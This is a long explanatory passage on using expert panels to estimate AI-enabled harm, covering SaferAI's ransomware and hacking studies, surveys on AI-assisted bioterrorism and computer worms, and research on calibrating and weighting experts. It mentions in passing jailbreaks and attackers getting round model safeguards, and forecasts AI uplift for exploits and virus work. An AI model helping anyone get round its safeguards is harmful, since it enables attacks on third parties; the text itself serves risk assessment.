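The estimated chance of success was 30% to 35% with the models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else about the attacks changed, the rate of successful attacks would rise in proportion, by 20% to 40% in the first case and 60% to 160% in the second.

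These figures come from very few people. The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, which left five complete sets of answers.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different estimates. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought the model would help only slightly, because real attacks are messier than puzzles. For the puzzle rated at 42 minutes, the first group's final estimates ranged from 35% to 45%, while everyone in the second group said 27% or 28%.

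The two groups almost agreed on the easiest puzzle. Their private estimates diverged on the second puzzle, after each group had held its first discussion. The experts may have disagreed about harder puzzles from the start, or each group's first discussion may have influenced its estimates for the rest of the session. If the discussions did influence the estimates, the study contains something closer to two independent opinions than five.

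Each expert gave a single probability without a range, so the interval that Murray and colleagues published reflects only disagreement between experts. If all five had answered 40% while privately thinking that anything from 10% to 90% was possible, the interval would have been almost zero width.

The experts also interpreted the question in different ways. Some wondered whether "can solve" meant solving a puzzle once or reliably, and others asked how well the company defended itself or how long the criminals had. Some participants noticed that they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle simply because it came next.

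### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled whole attacks in nine scenarios, from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that spy on each other. Each scenario divides the risk into the factors of SaferAI's method, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack, and includes a separate chance of success for each step. The researchers first used crime statistics and past cases to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, and had a specialist review the figures.

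A human panel then estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, moderately skilled criminal groups break into smaller companies through internet-facing software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists would.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. This low acceptance rate could bias the panel if, for example, people who worry about AI are more willing to spend weeks on the work. The experts had to estimate each of the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates required answers to IDEA's four questions, so each expert supplied about 200 numbers, with reasons, and then revised them after an online workshop. To reduce the load, the researchers skipped any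 step that criminals already complete at least 85% of the time.

They defined each level of ability by the hardest benchmark task a model can solve. The tasks came from Cybench for some factors and, for others, from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Under SaferAI's method, a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The experts had to infer what else such a model could do, and then estimate, for example, how many groups would attempt this kind of attack if they had the model.

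The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This doesn't necessarily mean the experts understood the probabilities better, because a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities still has a large effect on an estimated incident rate, because the estimate multiplies the number of attackers and the number of attempts by every other factor.

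The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that most colleagues disagree might reasonably be less certain. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's widest ranges always went with their most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no connection. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. For the expert at 0.08, a narrow range was almost no sign of agreement with the others.

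Even a high correlation is weak evidence of good judgement. The whole group may be wrong, as Murray and colleagues point out, and an expert with better information should be confident in estimates that differ from the group's. The correlation could also come from pooling estimates on different scales. Estimates of damage in dollars have wider ranges and larger distances from the average than estimates of a probability, so even an expert who never thought about the rest of the group would show a positive correlation.

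A few answers suggest that the task was too long or too complicated. One expert estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. This expert may have been tired, or may have concluded that the benchmark has no bearing on the factor.

Multiplying the panel's estimates together produced a highly skewed distribution for total damage. Its mean was above its 75th percentile, so the average came largely from a minority of very high values. The tail became heavier as the assumed AI ability increased, as it should when experts recognize that they are guessing about models nobody has built yet.

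### What the ranges describe

When an expert in this study says that an attack costs between $50,000 and $500,000, they are giving a range for the average cost of all such attacks. A single attack could cost far more or less. The ranges for the other factors also express epistemic uncertainty about averages.

In each round, the simulation selects one expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an expected yearly loss. It has only one loop, and Murray and colleagues state that all its randomness reflects uncertainty about the parameters rather than chance variation from year to year. They mention two-level simulation as a possible extension but left it out to keep the first version simple.

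The result is a probability distribution over the average yearly rate, so it can't serve as a forecast for any one year. The difference is small for common crimes. If successful attacks average 1,000 a year, chance moves the yearly total by only about 3%, much less than the experts' uncertainty about the average. It matters for rare events, though, because if attacks that shut down a power station average 0.2 a year, about four years in five will pass without one, and a distribution over the average doesn't show this.

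Even when attacks are common, the damage they cause in a year can depend on chance. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and the typical one costs $100,000, for a total of $100 million. Suppose also that one attack in 10,000 spreads out of control and costs $1 billion. Such an attack happens about once in ten years but adds an average of $100 million a year, which doubles the expected loss. An expert who considers only the typical attack will miss half of that.

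Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare events account for much of the total, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. They also note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Their single loop can give that probability for the expected loss, but not for the loss in the coming year.

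The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and offer the results for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree. A developer writing a safety case has further reasons for caution. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, and the researchers left out a factor for safeguards because determined attackers could usually get round them. The estimates also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so adding up their estimates would not give a total to compare with a risk threshold.

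### Epidemics

Biological risk is harder to estimate because experts have almost no past cases to work from. Three studies have nonetheless estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic and how AI might change it.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under 13 hypothetical findings about AI. One of these findings was that a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

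*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI governance non-profit GovAI, considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths an epidemic would cause, and combined them by simulation. Six specialists and five superforecasters then reviewed the report and gave their own figures.

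*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the third panel, which had 77 members: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel answered questions about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, and then estimated it again assuming various results from a repeat of the trial.

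| Source of the estimate | Yearly probability without the condition | Condition | Yearly probability if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median specialist | 0.3% | AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
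| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | The same | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Parry and colleagues, median | 0.3% | In a repeat trial, 25% of novices with AI succeed, against 5% without | 0.7% |

The similarity of the baselines is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. Righetti worked on the first study as well as his own, and his reviewers had read his figures before giving theirs, so anchoring could explain much of the agreement. The baselines also cover different events. Small-group terrorism is only one way people could cause an epidemic, so the probability of an epidemic from that source should be lower than the probability of one from any human cause.

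The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals for the rate itself, given by Righetti and his reviewers. Righetti's own interval for the AI scenario spans almost a factor of 90. His model also gives expected deaths, which rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are averages over very uneven years, since under the model about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic and the remaining one might have millions of deaths.

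The model also shows that risk can grow more slowly than the number of capable people. In the AI scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus grows about elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic grows sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are graduates without specialist training, and Righetti assumed that they are less likely to try than people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

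A specialist who answers 0.3% has combined chance and ignorance in one number. That specialist could be sure that such epidemics happen once in about 330 years, or could see a 3% chance that the true rate is one in ten years and otherwise expect none. Further evidence about AI would dramatically change the forecast of someone with the second view but hardly affect that of someone with the first. The 95% intervals in Williams and colleagues' survey show how precisely the sample estimates the median specialist's answer, so adding more specialists would narrow them even if nobody learned more about epidemics.

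The spread between individuals is much wider. In Parry and colleagues' panel, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A board that saw only the median of 0.3% would not know that a quarter of the panel thought the risk was at least three times higher and another quarter thought it was at least 60 times lower.

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards, which is closer to what a safety case needs. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and the law required synthetic DNA firms to screen customers and orders. A developer couldn't claim this whole reduction in a safety case, because it controls only some of these safeguards.

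### When the condition comes true

A conditional estimate becomes useful when its condition is met. Most of the specialists and superforecasters expected AI to match the best team on the virology test after 2030. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

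Taken literally, the median specialist's forecast for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3's result, and its median was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and some of the later group may not have known about the test. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical finding would change their minds. A model passing a test can sound more alarming as a hypothetical than it does after it has happened and nothing terrible has followed.

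Trial results had a modest effect on the later panel's estimates. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the three main laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, so AI gave no measurable help. The result was well below what most of the panel had predicted. Of the 65 members who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. The panel had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of that convergence may be due to conformity.

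These experiences suggest that a developer should ask its panel again when a condition comes true rather than simply look up the earlier answer. Looking up a conditional estimate takes little effort, but the estimate holds only if experts interpret a result the same way after it happens as they did beforehand.

### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI study, asked about both the overall risk from worms and its components. Worms are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, and the study focused on those that destroy or lock up data. It estimates that NotPetya, a worm of this kind, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

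The main obstacle to writing such a worm is finding what the report calls an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that works without any action by the user. The survey's condition was that an AI model with no safeguards, which anyone can download, enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months of full-time work. Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered each wave of the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026.

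Halstead and Righetti's risk model separates attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It implies that the condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated overall risk directly, their median probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled under the condition, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

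The dollar figures are not directly comparable, because the model counts only the first major attack and the direct question covered all of them. The tripled probability also understates the increase in the rate. If the probability went from 10% to 30%, the expected number of attacks a year would go from 0.11 to 0.36, which is 3.4 times as many. The understatement is larger at higher probabilities.

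The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed sharply about some of its parts, especially how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level hackers already are. Errors in different parts may have cancelled out. Respondents may also have settled on an overall figure that felt reasonable and given less thought to whether their other answers led to it. They had all read an early version of the report, so they shared a starting point.

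This survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They can't rule out that a model as capable as Claude Mythos would meet the condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

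### Asking about benchmarks or about the outcome

Some critics think SaferAI asks experts the wrong question. They would show experts the new model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. They think a benchmark score leaves out most of what the experts could learn about the model. Two models with the same Cybench score may differ greatly in how well they plan a long attack or recover from mistakes.

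Critics also object that a fixed formula multiplying attackers, attempts and success rates leaves out how attackers, defenders and governments adapt, unless somebody adds this. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. An expert who estimates total damage directly can allow for all of this. Experts may also agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total. In that case they don't accept the organisers' formula, and using it would hide their disagreement.

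The SaferAI researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. A broad question may lead each expert to imagine a different kind of attack, so nobody can tell whether their answers differ because they disagree about AI or because they read the question differently. The researchers also cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a problem into parts, though they accept that this may not carry over to AI. Their main argument is that a single figure for yearly damage doesn't show which step of an attack AI helps most, which a developer needs to know when choosing between safeguards.

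They agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, and are working on adding other evidence, such as tests in realistic simulated networks and records of real incidents. They also accept that the formula may lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. They would like to ask the same experts both narrow and direct questions and use the direct answers to correct the model, but have lacked the time and money.

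Neither side has decisive experimental evidence. Halstead and Righetti asked both kinds of question and got answers of broadly similar size, but this can't show which was closer to the truth. The critics' argument is stronger on the formula's omissions, since everyone agrees that attackers and defenders respond to each other. But in the pilot, experts' assumptions differed widely even on one narrow step, and a question about total damage leaves much more room for such differences.

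A developer's choice depends partly on timing. While the model is unfinished, the experts can only answer conditional questions about what it might be able to do. Shortly before release, they can see the model's test results, and the developer can ask them directly for the incident rate with its safeguards running. If the direct answer is five times the rate implied by the earlier estimates, the organisers can ask the experts which factor they no longer believe or what the formula left out.

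## How accurate expert judgements prove when checked

A company can't score its experts on a new model's incident rate before release, and if incidents are rare, a meaningful score may take years. Researchers therefore test experts on seed questions. Without such a check, experts' probabilities are hard to defend. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency began using expert probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because they had not been validated.

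### How often the truth falls inside the range

An expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that they usually contain it about 50% of the time. But many early experiments tested students or members of the public on general knowledge, so they may be weak evidence about specialists working on their own subject.

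Better evidence comes from 45 expert panels that Cooke and Goossens (2008) describe in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. Clients commissioned these panels for practical purposes, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. Each panel had 4 to 77 members and 5 to 55 seed questions. In total, 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions, but most concern quantities that nobody has measured, so only the answers to the seed questions can be checked.

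Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, examined 4,562 of the 90% ranges, from 203 experts on 27 of the panels. They compared the width of each panel's ranges with how far the true values fell from the middle of those ranges. On average, the ranges were only 54% as wide as they should have been. If the errors follow a bell curve, a "90%" range that narrow contains the true value about 63% of the time. Panel averages varied from 15% to 104% of the ideal width, and the panels on option prices and office rents were among the best. People in such fields soon learn whether they were right, which may help, whereas experts on severe AI incidents get hardly any such feedback. Lin and Wang had no measure of feedback, so they could not test whether it helps.

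More recent panels have not done much better. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, scored 320 experts from 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. They used the classical model's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the data to 530 experts, about three quarters still scored below 0.05.

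A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing the truth three or more times and a 0.2% chance of missing it five or more times, so a low score is strong evidence of overconfidence. A good score on ten questions is weak evidence of skill, because an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing it no more than twice.

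The format of the question matters too. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of IDEA's four-question format in which 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, a smaller shortfall than in earlier studies. This shortfall could still change a safety case. The expert in the earlier example was 80% confident of a rate between 0.02 and 2 incidents a year, with a best guess of 0.2. If that range has only a 68% chance of containing the true rate, the mean of the fitted lognormal curve rises from 1.0 to 2.9 incidents a year, and the chance of a rate above 2 rises from 10% to 16%.

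An analyst could correct for overconfidence by widening every range, but the result depends heavily on the curve fitted to each range. Stretching the same expert's range on a logarithmic scale by the average shortfall in the Delft panels would raise the mean to about 50 incidents a year. Nobody on the panel would believe that figure, which comes almost entirely from the extreme tail of the lognormal. The chance of a rate above two a year would rise to a more believable 24%. A developer that corrects for overconfidence should probably report the chance of exceeding particular rates, and ask the expert separately how high the rate could go.

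### Whether to give the best scorers more weight

Cooke and Goossens tested the classical model's performance weights by multiplying each combined forecast's calibration score by its information score. In 27 of 45 panels, the performance-weighted combination beat both the equally weighted one and the best single expert. In another 15, the model gave all the weight to the best expert. The equally weighted combination scored highest in one panel.

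This comparison is biased towards performance weighting, because the analysts used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge the result. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, proposed a fairer test that removes one seed question, recalculates the weights, checks how well the new combination predicts the missing answer, and repeats this for every question. He tried it on 14 studies, and performance weighting did better in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well about 21% of the time.

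In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), Cooke, who invented the model, replied that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads appears four times as credible, so the combined forecast rises to 68% for heads and gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted forecast does badly on every toss.

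The bias is real, though the example is extreme because real experts are rarely wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. Holding back several questions at once reduces the bias. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In the larger collection that Cooke and colleagues analysed, they did better in 42 of 49.

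These results show that performance weighting usually gives a better combined score on new questions. For a safety case, it matters that this advantage came from much narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, the information score with performance weighting was about double that with equal weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Both methods had acceptable calibration on the held-out questions, with average scores of 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weights. Perfect calibration would average 0.5.

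Narrower ranges help someone choosing between two flood barriers, but a board that wants to know whether the incident rate could exceed a limit cares more about the upper end of the range. These tests provide little evidence about the upper end, because a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test, and true values should exceed the 95% quantile only once in twenty questions. The information score is also insensitive to the tails.

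The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them, their weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the questions chosen.

Some of this instability comes from luck, and researchers disagree about how much. Lin and Wang attributed only 13% of the variation in overconfidence within panels to differences between experts and 18% to differences between questions. The rest came mostly from chance in the true values. They concluded that choosing experts by their seed scores may achieve little. That seems too pessimistic for a long test, because luck averages out. By their figures, if everyone on a panel answers the same ten questions, about two thirds of the variation in experts' average scores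 reflects real differences between them, compared with about a third for three questions. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed much of the same data with a simpler measure and concluded that experts differ enough to justify unequal weights.

Cooke and colleagues tested the role of luck in another way. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, which produced imaginary experts with no consistent skill, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If real experts differed only by luck, the average calibration score of the real panel should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimated that in about a fifth of panels the experts may not differ consistently.

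The evidence against averaging quantiles is stronger. Colson and Cooke report that this method produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights did so in only one. Averaging probabilities also gives better single estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true number, with or without performance weights.

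A developer could therefore use equally weighted probabilities as its main forecast and calculate the performance-weighted version as a check. If the two lead to different release decisions, the board should find out which experts account for the difference and why.

### Reputation and discussion

Seed questions take a lot of work to write, but reputation has been a poor way to identify the best forecasters. Colson and Cooke (2018) cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them also gave poor results. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts with strong credentials had calibration scores ranging from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

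Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. McKenzie and colleagues found experts and novices about equally overconfident. Knowledge can bring an expert's best guess closer to the truth, but if the expert also gives a narrower range, that range may miss the true value just as often. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts about world politics, describes earlier research in which specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when forecasting changes of leader. But reviewers often exaggerated how badly the specialists had done, according to the study.

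People seem to differ consistently in how overconfident they are. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) reports that these differences were stable over time among students, professional traders and investment bankers. This is a reason to keep scoring the same experts from one release to the next.

There is less evidence on whether discussion helps. It brought Hemming and colleagues' starfish estimates much closer to the truth, but taking the median without discussion would have removed most of the error. In SaferAI's pilot on hacking puzzles, the two groups gave estimates that can't both have been right, and discussion may have pushed them apart.

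Discussion is probably most useful for finding misunderstandings, such as when an expert has counted attempted attacks instead of successful ones. A developer can check whether it also improves the estimates by including seed questions both before and after the discussion. If the later ranges are narrower but contain fewer true answers, the discussion has made the panel more confident and less accurate.

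### Why small rates are hard to confirm

Nuclear engineers have relied on expert judgement for longer than people in most fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its use of experts in a 1975 study and found large differences of opinion. It later worked with the European Union on panels that estimated the consequences of a reactor accident, and seven of these are in the Delft database. Weighting the experts equally gave three of the seven panels calibration scores of 0.001 or less. Weighting them by performance raised two of those scores to 0.25 and 0.52, but these were measured on the same questions used to set the weights. It didn't help the third panel, on how radioactive material moves through soil, because all four experts had done badly. Cooke and Goossens rechecked the data, found no satisfactory explanation and blamed bad luck and the small size of the panel.

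Those panels estimated things that scientists can measure, such as how quickly particles settle on the ground. Accident rates are harder to check because accidents are rare, and the few that occur do not test high and low estimates equally well. Suppose a panel expects 0.1 incidents a year from a new model and a critic expects one a year. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible first-year record under both views:

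| Incidents in the first year | Probability if the rate is 0.1 | Probability if the rate is 1 | Rate the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.1, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 9% | 37% | 1, by 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 18% | 1, by about 40 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6% | 1, by about 400 to 1 |

Three incidents would practically refute the panel's estimate, while a year without incidents would support it only slightly. The critic's rate is ten times higher, so each incident multiplies the odds in the critic's favour by ten. Each year of use multiplies the odds in the panel's favour by e^0.9, or about 2.5. One incident in about two and a half years would therefore favour neither side.

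Smaller rates take much longer to check. If the panel expects 0.001 incidents a year and the critic expects 0.01, a year of use without incidents favours the panel's estimate by a factor of only e^0.009, or about 1.009. It would take about 256 such years to offset a single incident. So although a few incidents can quickly reveal a large error, almost no realistic record is long enough to confirm a very small rate.

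Industries with many similar machines can check expert estimates sooner by pooling their records. Suppose experts claim that a reactor has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation. About 400 reactors would then average 0.4 accidents per decade. If the true rate were ten times higher, they would average four, and a decade with four accidents would have less than a 0.1% chance if the experts were right. A decade of records from the same fleet would not be enough to establish that the rate is as low as one in 100,000 years, because the chance of seeing no accidents is 96% at that rate and still 67% at one in 10,000.

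AI developers can pool sessions in the same way, but they can't pool years in which one model replaces another. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that AI alignment lacks the data on past rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make aviation's numerical targets meaningful. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours amounts to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can defend such a figure partly because they understand how the parts fail.

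The lack of incidents can still rule out high estimates. Murray and colleagues note that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate most risk models, but that the absence of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound. They add that a model which predicts a tenfold increase in damage is easy to question if yearly damage stays the same. A developer should therefore write down before release how many incidents would show that its experts were wrong. In the example above, even two incidents in the first year should be enough to reopen the safety case.

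### What forecasts about AI have got wrong

Some of the expert panels' forecasts about AI can already be checked, and the errors went in both directions. AI matched the best virologists years earlier than the biosecurity panel expected, and the computer-worm panel's dates now look too late as well. But AI helped novices in the laboratory less than Parry and colleagues' panel expected.

So experts expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, and assumed too readily that those capabilities would help people in practice. If a risk model multiplies the two estimates, the errors may partly cancel, but that can't be relied on. Three examples are also far too few for a calibration score. The biosecurity survey had 68 respondents, but if most of them shared one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's opinion.

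The second kind of error matters more for a release decision. Experts who see a finished model's test results don't need to guess when it will acquire an ability, but they still have to judge what people will do with it. Their estimates should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI's simulated deployment, which used far more data than any panel could review, scored no better on average than that assumption. A developer could score its experts against the same assumption on common misbehaviour. If they do no better, there is little reason to trust their estimates for rare incidents.

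SaferAI's test with three falsified probabilities is limited evidence of accuracy. The forewarned reviewer's comments pointed in the right direction all three times, but random guesses of "too high" or "too low" would do so one time in eight. The original values were estimates, not measured frequencies, so the result suggests that a specialist can notice when somebody has distorted the field's usual opinion, but it can't show whether that opinion is correct.

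### From seed questions to unprecedented incidents

All the evidence for scoring experts depends on the assumption that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Researchers can rarely test this assumption, because people consult experts when they can't observe the answer.

One of the Delft panels allowed a direct test. Five portfolio managers and risk analysts forecast 16 indices of office rents in Dutch cities, which served as seed questions, and the rents of 15 individual properties. Cooke and Goossens checked all 31 forecasts a year later. The performance-weighted combination, which consisted of one portfolio manager's answers, had a calibration score of 0.33 on the seed questions and 0.82 on the full set. The equally weighted combination scored 0.06 and 0.005. The manager's skill therefore carried over to the properties, but this test only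 shows that it carried over from average office rents to individual ones.

Colson and Cooke report that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict their performance in their own field. Cooke and colleagues add that if the differences between experts came from something specific to the seed questions, such as one expert being tired when answering them, then success on held-out seed questions would not predict success on the real ones. Their shuffling test makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for the differences, but it can't show that an expert who understands office rents, or common chatbot failures, also understands catastrophes.

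For AI incidents, some of the questions a safety case must answer are much closer than others to the questions used to test experts. Experts who accurately predicted how often the last model gave harmful medical advice have shown a skill directly relevant to predicting the same rate for the next model. Their score is weaker evidence that they can predict how many deaths such advice causes, and almost no evidence that they can predict how often a model will help somebody release a virus, which also depends on what a few people decide to do. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, expertise in predicting it may not exist.

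Cooke and Goossens argue that expert judgement is appropriate only where there are relevant theories and measurements, even if nobody can measure the quantity itself. They would accept a question about how poisonous a new chemical is to humans, because scientists can test it on other species, but not one about the intentions of a god. If an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend a more modest aim, such as describing the range of opinion in the field.

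For frequent harms, a developer can score the experts and use their distributions as estimates of the rate. For incidents without precedent, it can ask experts about measurable steps towards them, such as how often users get past a safeguard, and score those answers. The estimate for the final step, from a bypassed safeguard to mass deaths, will still rest on untested opinions. The developer should label that estimate as a survey of opinion in the safety case, and the board should be wary of any release that depends on it being accurate to within a factor of ten.

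### When the experts work for the developer

Staff who join their own company's panel may gain from the model's release. They may hold shares in the company, have promised customers a release date, or have built the safeguard whose failure rate they are estimating. This can bias their estimates downward even if they are honest, because people who have spent a year fixing a filter's weaknesses can easily remember the ones they fixed and overlook the rest. Estimates could also be biased upward, for example if a safety team needs a high one to justify its budget.

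Seed questions only partly protect against biased estimates. The classical model rewards experts for answering honestly only on questions that the organisers will score. An employee could answer those carefully, earn a high weight and then give too low an estimate of the incident rate, which nobody can check for years. The calibration score also doesn't distinguish optimists from pessimists. If the true answers to ten seed questions all fell between an expert's median and 95% quantile, the expert would score about 0.001. An expert would get the same score if they all fell between the 5% quantile and the median. The first expert consistently guesses too low, which is the more dangerous fault in a safety case. Organisers should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as the score, and compare staff with outsiders.

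The joint European and American nuclear panels dealt with competing interests by choosing experts from different groups and giving them equal weight. Cooke and Goossens call this "political consensus" and distinguish it from weighting experts by performance. Political consensus makes a panel fairer to the groups involved, but equal numbers will not cancel out the groups' biases if those biases differ in size.

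Even a panel of only outside experts may depend on the developer for its evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers with such independent verification could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. If developers' test results are checked as little, any errors in them will carry over into the outside experts' judgements.

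Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For an incident-rate panel, the auditors would see the raw test results as well as the company's summary, and would choose some of the seed questions. The company should also publish the staff's and outsiders' estimates separately. If the staff's median is 0.1 incidents a year and the outsiders' is 1, an average would hide the disagreement that the board most needs to investigate.

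## Language models as simulated experts

A developer that wants separate estimates from staff and outsiders needs more experts, and few people understand both AI and the harm in question. IDEA is a variation of the Delphi method, a multi-round procedure. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A US risk assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years.

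SaferAI used simulated experts for all but the ransomware scenario because its nine scenarios required thousands of estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two rounds took 11 minutes and cost about $11. At that price, a developer could repeat the exercise whenever its test results changed, provided the answers were good enough to use.

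### How a simulated expert produces an estimate

Murray and colleagues published SaferAI's prompts. To estimate a probability, such as the chance that criminals with AI get their software to run on a company's computers, the procedure goes as follows:

1. A language model writes profiles of five specialists. One is a "red team operator", who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences, and the profile describes this person's background, character and way of reasoning.
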